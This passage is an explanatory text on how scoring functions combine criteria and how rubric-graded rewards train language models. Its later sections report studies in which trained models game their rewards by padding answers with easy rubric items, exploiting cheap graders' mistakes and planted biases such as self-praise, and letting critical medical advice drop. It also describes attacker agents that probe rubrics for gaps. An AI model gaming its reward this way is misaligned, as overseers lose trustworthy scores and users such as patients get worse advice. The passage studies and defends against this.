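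Suppose rent has a weight of 0.5 and a straight-line value curve from €700 to €1,500. Each euro of rent then changes the score by 0.5/800, or 0.000625. If the analyst extends the range to €2,300 but leaves the weight at 0.5, each euro changes the score by half as much, because the same weight is spread over €1,600 instead of €800.

Widening the range of rents changes how the function trades rent against distance. If rent and distance each have a weight of 0.5 and distance runs from 5 to 20 kilometres, living one kilometre closer to work is worth about €53 a month with the narrower range of rents and about €107 with the wider one, although the tenant's preferences haven't changed. To keep the original trade-off, the analyst would have to raise rent's weight to about 0.67 and lower distance's to about 0.33. Anyone who extends a range so that an optimiser can consider more options therefore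 has to revise the weights too.

Riabacke and colleagues report that in many experiments people changed their weights too little when the ranges changed, even when the method explicitly mentioned the ranges. The researchers knew of no method that had solved this problem. One explanation, from von Nitzsch and Weber, is that people anchor on a general idea of how important a criterion is.

A similar problem arises when a language model grades answers against a rubric. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied graders whose score for each criterion reflects how strongly they lean towards "yes" over "no". The average scores of answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't are far apart for some criteria and close together for others, so criteria with equal weights have unequal influence on the combined score.

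Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gap made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the correct verdicts. On one dataset, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because widening a criterion's narrow gap also magnifies the random errors in its scores. They got better results by limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers.

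### Asking people for weights

In *swing weighting*, the analyst asks people to imagine an option at the worst level on every criterion. For the tenant, this is a flat that costs €1,500 and is 20 kilometres from work. She says which criterion she would most like to move to its best level. If she chooses rent, the change from €1,500 to €700 gets 100 points. She then scores the change from 20 kilometres to 5 relative to that, say 60 points. Dividing each score by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 for rent and 0.375 for distance.

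The *trade-off method* uses pairs of imaginary options. One flat costs €700 and is 20 kilometres from work, and the other costs €1,500 and is 5 kilometres away. The tenant prefers the cheaper flat, so the analyst raises its rent until she finds the two equally good. Suppose this happens at €1,200, which was the midpoint of her value curve and scores 0.5. The two flats must have equal total scores, so

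$$0.5\, w_{\text{rent}} = w_{\text{distance}}$$

The weights are therefore about 0.67 and 0.33.

Swing weighting is quicker and doesn't require a value curve. The trade-off method is harder for people, but it requires them to say exactly what they would give up. Riabacke and colleagues report that the trade-off method tends to give more weight to the most important criterion than swing weighting does, as in this example. Using both methods shows an analyst how much the weights depend on how the question is asked, though not which weights are right.

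Some methods don't take ranges into account. In the original version of a method called SMART, people give the least important criterion ten points and score the others relative to it. Critics objected to leaving out the ranges, and a later version called SMARTS added swing weighting.

How an analyst divides the criteria also affects their weights. Sun and colleagues describe work by Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) on *splitting bias*, the tendency to give a criterion more total weight when it is divided into several parts. Jacobi and Hobbs think people anchor on equal weights for all the parts. This could easily happen in a rubric, where one essential decision may be a single item while minor advice is split into ten.

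### How easy items outweigh a critical one

Suppose a rubric for medical advice has six pass-or-fail items. The critical item, telling the patient to go to hospital, is worth 5 points. The other five are easy, such as reminding the patient to drink water, and are worth 2 points each, so the maximum score is 15.

Answer A meets all five easy items but doesn't send the patient to hospital, and gets 10 points, or 0.67. Answer B sends the patient to hospital but meets only two easy items, and gets 9 points, or 0.60. Answer A therefore scores higher under the weighted sum, even though it could leave a seriously ill person at home.

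| Rule | Answer A (misses the critical item) | Answer B (meets it) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Strict priority, with the critical item first | Loses | Wins |
| Weighted sum, but 0 if the critical item is missed | 0 | 0.60 |

The geometric mean and the minimum stop answer A from winning, but they also give 0 to answer B because it misses some easy items. Replacing each 0 with a small positive score makes A win again under the geometric mean. If a missed item scores 0.1, A gets about 0.46 and B about 0.40. With pass-or-fail items, the geometric mean then depends only on the total weight of the missed items, so it always ranks answers in the same order as the weighted sum.

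Strict priority and the conditional sum in the last row both choose answer B. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a version of the conditional sum. An answer gets 0 if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it gets the ordinary weighted sum.

Raising the weight of the critical item would also work here. Answer B wins if that item is worth more than 6 points. If it is worth more than 10, no combination of easy items can outweigh it, so it has strict priority over them. But this threshold rises with every easy item added to the rubric.

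Another option is to put items into all-or-nothing groups and add up the groups' points. Suppose the critical item forms a 9-point group with the two easy items that answer B meets, and the other three easy items form a 6-point group. Answer B then scores 0.60 and answer A scores 0.40. But the result depends on the grouping. If the critical item were grouped with two easy items that answer B misses, B would score 0 and answer A would win again.

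### A study that changed only the combining rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether this problem affects real training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, usually of 20 to 30 criteria, and another language model graded the answers. They used reinforcement learning, with eight answers to each question. In the main comparisons, they kept the questions, criteria and training algorithm the same and changed how they turned the criteria into a reward.

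The table gives two scores, both out of 100 and averaged over three training runs, except for the untrained model. *Coverage* is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
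| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical items tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, with one overall mark for the answer | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

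An optimiser of expected reward favours the easy items because each one earns a fixed amount however little effort it takes. For the six-item rubric, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \frac{5p_c + 2(p_1 + \dots + p_5)}{15}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that an answer meets the critical item and $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the probabilities for the easy ones. Raising $p_c$ by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected reward, and raising an easy item's probability by 0.1 adds 0.013. If the critical item requires medical reasoning that the model can't do reliably, while each easy item takes one sentence, adding those sentences is the easiest way to earn more.

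Grouping changes these rewards. Suppose the critical item and two easy ones form a 9-point group, and the model meets the critical item 20% of the time and each easy one 90% of the time, independently. Raising an easy item's probability by 0.1 now adds about 0.011, while raising the critical item's by 0.1 adds about 0.049. The critical item is now worth 4.5 times as much as an easy one, up from 2.5 times. Tripling the weights of critical items may have failed because most easy items still earned their own reward.

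The researchers also measured the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could do both and still score higher. When the same items were grouped, mentioning an item changed the reward by −0.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

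### How much of the damage comes from adding

The grouped items are the cleanest test because the researchers left their wording unchanged. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Its three runs scored between 31.9 and 38.8, all higher than the best weighted-sum run, which scored 28.4. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but made little difference to appropriateness, which was 27.1.

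The single overall mark did slightly better than grouping, but it changed more than how the scores were combined, because a grader that marks the whole answer can also penalise faults that no item covers, such as burying the main advice. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring. Marking each rewritten group from 0 to 3 gave an appropriateness of 36.3. The study is therefore good evidence against adding up many separate small items, but it doesn't show that a reward needs vetoes.

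Missing criteria probably caused some of the damage too. The researchers kept the weighted sum but added one item for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose almost as much as it had with grouping, to 34.2. They do not count the item as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the doctors' criteria.

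No change to the combining rule restored the untrained model's appropriateness. Even with rewritten groups, answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The reward still adds the groups together, so extra material still increases it.

The weighted sum was less harmful outside medicine. On a separate set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, where items often require a derivation rather than just a mention, grouping the original items recovered only a few points.

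The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures. On a set of answers that doctors had already assessed, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. But the measured damage depends heavily on the grader. Appropriateness in medicine fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded it, and by 8.2 points when the grader was a model from the same family as the training grader.

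### When a veto does harm

The minimum has also worked well in training. *Stop Summation* (2025) studies models rewarded for each step of their reasoning. Adding up the rewards led a model to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem. In the paper's example, using the minimum instead made all the steps less likely, especially the first incorrect one.

Letting one failed item veto credit for others makes a score more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose an answer meets all 30 items of a rubric, but the grader has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one. With equal weights, a weighted sum loses 2% of its value on average. If the items form five all-or-nothing groups of six, the average loss is about 11%. If all 30 must pass for any credit, the answer gets 0 about 45% of the time.

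Prediction errors can cause the same trouble. In the tyre-tread example, the best recipe had a predicted abrasion index of 136.4, and anything below 120 scores 0. If the prediction were about 17 too high, the recipe's overall score would be 0 instead of 0.596. NIST stresses the need to test the recipe, partly because some of the prediction formulas fit the data poorly.

A very strict rule can also leave the optimiser with nothing to learn from. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a reward that treated the whole rubric as a single all-or-nothing requirement. In about two thirds of cases, all eight answers to a question got the same reward, so the reward didn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as when the rubric was split into several groups, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

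When the combined score is the minimum, only improvements to the worst score can raise it. If a river scores 0.2 for fish, raising all its other scores from 0.3 to 0.9 leaves the combined score at 0.2. If the ambulance managers scored a plan by its worst-served district, the optimiser would spend the whole budget on cutting one remote village's response time from 40 minutes to 38 rather than save any time elsewhere.

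Strict priority can give up a large gain on a lower-ranked criterion for a tiny gain on a higher-ranked one. If the managers put speed first, a plan with a mean response of 7 minutes beats one that is a second slower and costs half as much. Cost would matter only when plans tied exactly on speed, which rarely happens with a continuous criterion.

If the managers ignore differences of less than ten seconds, their preferences can form a circle. Suppose three plans have mean response times of 7:00, 7:08 and 7:16 and cost £18 million, £16 million and £14 million. The second plan beats the first on cost, and the third beats the second on cost, but the first beats the third on speed. No plan is best, and no encoded function can represent these preferences. Rounding every response time to a fixed ten-second band would remove the circle, but the edge of each band would then be a sharp cutoff.

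### Finding out which rule people mean

People rarely state a combining rule, but an analyst can work out a suitable one from a few comparisons. Suppose the ambulance managers give speed and care equal importance. The analyst asks them to compare a plan that scores 1 on speed and 0 on care with one that scores 0.5 on both. If they find the plans equally good, a weighted sum fits. If they prefer the balanced plan, the analyst can lower both its scores together until they find the two plans equally good. If that happens at about 0.37 on both criteria, the multiplicative rule with the numbers in the river example would fit.

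If people would reject the unbalanced plan however large its gains elsewhere, they are describing a requirement. The analyst can then make a minimum standard of care a condition and use a weighted sum to compare the plans that meet it. It is safest to keep such conditions few and reserve them for things someone can measure reliably, because each one adds a chance of rejecting a good plan by mistake.

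Sometimes one criterion matters only if another is met. Advice on how much of a drug to take is worthless if it is the wrong drug, but a weighted sum would still give credit for a correct dose. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of how the items in each rubric depend on one another and adjusts their scores accordingly. This avoids rejecting the whole answer because of one failed item, but the graph is another part of the function that can be wrong.

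## Learning the function from comparisons, ratings and rubrics

An analyst can also ask the ambulance managers to judge whole plans, without asking about curves, weights or combining rules. If the managers see two maps of station sites, with the delays and costs of each plan, they can probably say which they prefer, even if they don't know how many pounds a minute is worth. Readers can compare two chatbot answers in the same way. A computer can then look for a function that reproduces these judgments.

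Learning from comparisons helps most when people recognise a good option but can't explain what makes it good. But they have to take in the whole of each option. Someone who compares two 10,000-character medical answers may skim both and choose the tidier one, and a function fitted to such choices will reward tidiness.

### Fitting value curves to choices

The *UTA methods* (from the French for "additive utilities"), which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced in the early 1980s, start from a person's ranking of a few options. They fit a value curve for each criterion so that the options' total scores rank them in the same order. Each curve is made of straight segments, so the only unknowns are their slopes, which linear programming can find.

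As in Ghaderi and Kadziński's method, each preference becomes a constraint on the function $V$. UTA also allows for errors. In one version, the program solves

$$\text{minimise } \sum z_{ab} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(a) - V(b) + z_{ab} \ge \varepsilon \text{ whenever the person prefers } a \text{ to } b$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number and each error $z_{ab}$ is at least 0. If the errors add up to 0, the function reproduces every preference.

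In *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando used this version with 128 potential car buyers in Portugal, repeatedly showing each buyer three cars and asking which one they would choose. People who answer many separate questions can contradict themselves, and if their choices form a cycle, at least one error must be above 0. The buyers were often inconsistent, but the fitted functions still reproduced their choices with fairly small errors.

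Many functions may fit the same judgments equally well, so a good fit doesn't mean that the program has found the right one. Suppose the ambulance managers judge plans by speed and cost, both with straight-line curves, so that only the weights are unknown. They prefer plan A to plan B and plan C to plan D. Any weight for speed between about 0.43 and 0.67 reproduces both choices. The table shows the total scores of these plans and two new ones, E and F, under two weights in that range.

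| Plan | Speed score | Cost score | Total if speed has a weight of 0.5 | Total if speed has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Both weights fit the managers' answers perfectly, but F scores higher with one and E with the other. The analyst could ask the managers about E and F directly, but an optimiser that searches trillions of plans will keep finding new pairs like this one.

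The program therefore needs a rule for choosing among functions that fit equally well. Without one, it may return an extreme function that puts all the weight on one criterion, and an optimiser would then ignore the others. A variant called UTASTAR finds several extreme functions and averages them. Dias and colleagues instead minimise the total error and then, without increasing it, maximise the smallest slope. With no answers to fit, this rule would give straight lines and equal weights, so it favours equal weights wherever the answers leave room. In their study, the resulting functions agreed better with what the same buyers said in a more detailed elicitation.

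### The Bradley–Terry model and reward models

UTA treats contradictory answers as errors. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, treats them as normal. It gives each option a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

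The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the difference between the two scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The calculation also works backwards, from preferences to scores. If 75 out of 100 people prefer A to B, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. If 75 out of 100 also prefer B to C, then A's score is about 2.2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that 90 out of 100 will prefer A to C. If only 60 do, no set of scores fits all three results.

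To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number. They then collect prompts with two answers each and ask people which answer is better. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.8. These scores imply a 35% chance that the person would choose as they did, and the loss is 1.04. Training adjusts the model to raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's. If the scores swap, the probability rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.44. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on training.

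After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared. But it may have billions of parameters, none of which is a value curve that an analyst could show to the people who made the choices.

A large difference between two scores means that people agree about which option is better, not necessarily that it is much better. If 99 out of 100 tenants prefer a flat that costs €1 a month less than an identical one, the model scores it 4.6 higher. If 60 out of 100 prefer a flat that costs €200 less but is further from work, the model scores it only 0.4 higher. An optimiser that adds these scores to a score for something else would treat the €1 saving as a much bigger improvement.

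### Pooling many people's comparisons

Developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many people. If 60% of the comparisons favour a short answer over a long one, the model scores the short answer 0.4 higher. The difference is the same whether each person chooses the short answer 60% of the time, or 60% of people always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. In the second case, a system trained to maximise the score will give everyone short answers, although it could have pleased both groups by asking which they wanted.

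Pooling also discards information about how strongly each person feels. The 60% may only slightly prefer short answers, while the other 40% can't use them. People who make more comparisons also have more influence on the scores, unless developers correct the imbalance.

The pooled ranking can depend on which other options people compared. Suppose 55 out of 100 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 45 rank them B, C, A, and everyone compares every pair.

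| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so B gets the highest score. Without C in the data, A would have come first, because 55 people prefer it to B. B may well be the better compromise, but nobody decided that it was.

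Dias and colleagues avoided these problems by fitting a separate function for each car buyer. If the buyers must share a car, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each of them, but that person can see where they disagree.

### Ratings or comparisons

People can also rate each answer separately, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, instead of comparing answers. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines ratings with comparisons to find the best few of many candidates, such as job applicants or language models, using a limited number of evaluations.

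Ratings can take less time and effort to give, and a few of them show roughly how good a candidate is. But a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, and it takes many ratings to separate candidates of similar quality. Comparisons are clearer and better at separating such candidates, but choosing the pairs is difficult. A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, and many of these match two candidates that have no chance of being selected.

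A comparison can also provide information about candidates outside the pair. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, and B then beats C, A is probably better than D, although nobody compared A with D. A later rating of B alone also changes the estimates for A, C and D.

Goldberger and Rudi assume that each candidate has one hidden quality score, which influences both its ratings and its comparisons. Their method chooses each evaluation by how much it should reduce the uncertainty that matters for the selection, relative to its cost. They expect ratings to be more useful early on, when it is unclear which candidates are good, and comparisons to be more useful later. In simulations, their method beat the few existing methods they tested, but the simulated evaluators behaved as the model assumes, and real evaluators may not.

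Their method chooses from a fixed list, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has written yet. The same reasoning still suggests that developers should collect many comparisons between good answers, because the optimiser will choose among those. Ratings can also show whether the better of two answers is good enough to use, which comparisons can't. Adding the same number to every Bradley–Terry score doesn't change the predictions, so the scores alone can't distinguish two excellent answers from two terrible ones.

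### Rubrics graded by a language model

A reward model gives a score without reasons, but with a rubric, developers can read the items and see which ones an answer passed. Sometimes experts write the items, as doctors did for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Hiring experts is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the rubrics instead, as in RubricHub, a large collection used for training.

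A grader then decides whether each item applies to the answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula for turning these verdicts into a score:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, which is negative for something an answer should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for a feverish child gives 5 points for sending the family to hospital, 2 for mentioning fluids and −3 for recommending aspirin. An answer that only sends them to hospital earns 5 points for that and 3 for not recommending aspirin, so it scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. An empty answer scores 0.3. HealthBench's own formula subtracts points for bad items and divides by the positive points only, which would give these two answers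 0.71 and 0.

Turning an idea of a good answer into separate items loses some of the judgment before any grading begins. One RubricHub question asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. Its 16-item rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, but it also asks for a brief answer. A parent would probably be happy with "usually between one and four", which would fail all three of those requirements.

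Pass-or-fail verdicts lose more information, because each one is a sharp cutoff. Small differences in an item's wording can also change the verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues told their graders to fail an item if any part of it was missing from the answer, except after phrases such as "for example" or "including", where one example was enough. An item about ways to save electricity, "such as" lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging devices, therefore passes if the answer mentions only the bulbs. Adding up the verdicts also lets passes on easy items make up for failing a critical one.

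### When the grader is wrong

A system trained against a rubric can raise its score without writing better answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It may exploit the grader's mistakes or gaps in the rubric that even a perfect grader would miss. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two, and found grader errors by changing the grader while keeping the rubric and answers the same.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect training.

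On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10% of all medical items and 20% of all science items.

During training with GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply and kept rising, but in medicine the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. To measure how much of the progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues took the items that had just started to pass, every 25 steps, and calculated the share of their weight that the whole panel rejected.

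| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the error rates on untrained answers, because they count only items that pass. The trend is more informative. As training went on, a growing share of the medical system's new points came from the cheap grader's mistakes. Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. When the system was trained with the cheap grader, its HealthBench scores, which came from another grader, also peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain.

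Both training graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of an item. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. Language models wrote and sorted the descriptions of these mistakes.

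Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. The trained model answers each question again with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, this difference shrinks, and when it stops shrinking, further training probably isn't helping. The measure followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Using it to decide when to stop had a small benefit in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini. The resulting panel score was at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below when training stopped at the highest training score.

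### Adding a known bias on purpose

A real grader may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a system is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. One grader scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 points if the answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself. The gap between the average training score and the average rubric score is half the share of answers with that feature, so a gap of 0.1 means that one answer in five has it.

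They trained Qwen3-4B with four different biases on each of two task sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (which tests instruction following). In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias. The *odds ratio* in the table shows whether good answers were more likely than poor ones to have the feature during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means good answers were less likely to have it.

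| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Exploitation mostly began earlier when the feature was already common among good answers, perhaps because ordinary training also rewarded the feature in those cases. This pattern comes from only six runs and needs further testing, but it suggests that the biases a system exploits first may be hard to notice because they look like part of a good answer.

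Without an added bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below that of the untrained model. With bonuses for particular words and for friendly phrases, training still raised the score slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to detect exploitation, but they don't offer a way to prevent it. The agent reads the training logs, compares early answers with later ones, and looks for a feature that has spread among high-scoring answers. It can't see the rubric score without the bonus. The best version was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. A simpler monitor that judged selected steps separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one strong bias, so detection may be harder in ordinary training.

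### When the rubric leaves something out

To find omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models judge answers without it. The judges compared medical answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained with the stronger grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

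| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubric items ask for. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the pass rate for the first kind of item rose from 28% to 43%, while the rate for the second fell from 52% to 50%. Answers became almost three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead someone.

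The changes happened together, but this evidence doesn't show that the missing items caused them. The instructions for judging without a rubric also told the models to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have strengthened the preference for the untrained model. The result does agree with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where adding one item about answering the question and staying within its scope recovered some of the lost quality.

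Using a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini, still reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Grader errors therefore probably caused more than half of the damage in these runs. The remaining fall may be partly due to the better grader's own mistakes as well as the omissions.

### Dropping items at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the items each time it calculates the reward. All the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores are still comparable. This requires no extra grading.

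They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the system on new questions and had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade the answers against the full rubrics. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

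The next table gives the results for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters. The late scores and gaps are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Items dropped | Best score from Sonnet | Late score from Sonnet | Late gap between graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
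| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline, especially in science, but most of the gap remained. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than training with dropout to the end. Developers need a trusted grader during training to find the peak, and at the listed prices Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so dropout is most useful to those who can't afford such checks.

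Dropout can also be too high. On medical questions, dropping about 60% of the items gave a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none. The smallest model gained nothing from 50% dropout on these questions, and its gap grew.

Many rubrics contain several items that test nearly the same thing. If two such items each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, so a shortcut that satisfies them is still usually rewarded. Yang, Guo and colleagues grouped similar items and dropped each group together, which raised Sonnet's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain came from the one setting where they ran each method twice, and in the other pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher. Every other result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

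On average, dropout rewards the same things as the full rubric, with more noise. It can make existing items harder to exploit without adding any that the writers forgot.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find gaps in rubrics before training starts. In one example, the rubric for a question asking for the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. Other gaps come from items that are too vague, which can let a wrong definition pass.

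Their system, RubricArmor, uses several language-model agents:

1. An attacker writes a bad answer that it expects to get full marks.
2. A grader checks that the answer does get full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious fault.
3. A repair agent changes the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The grader checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other items still work.

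The cycle runs up to seven times for each rubric, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a language model wrote in one go scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Its accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 items on average in one set of tests, so most of the improvement came from better items.

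Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three language models with these rubrics and compared them with models trained on other rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a test that corrects for answer length, the win rate of a three-billion-parameter model rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. A stronger model's win rate rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%. These tests compare finished models, not training scores with reference scores, and the researchers describe them as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking.

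The method can fix only the faults that its attacker finds and its judge recognises. It also can't list everything an answer might get wrong. An item that rules out putting Paris in Asia leaves thousands of other mistakes uncovered. A general item such as "contains no factual errors" covers them all, but it works only if the grader can spot the errors.

### How far the reference graders agree with people

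In all these studies, the reference scores also come from language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science. They measured agreement using *macro-F1*, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 for perfect agreement.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
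| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues say this is similar to how well human graders agree with one another. But the experts used different rubrics and graded answers from older models that had not been trained against them. The panel may overrate an optimised answer in ways this test can't reveal.

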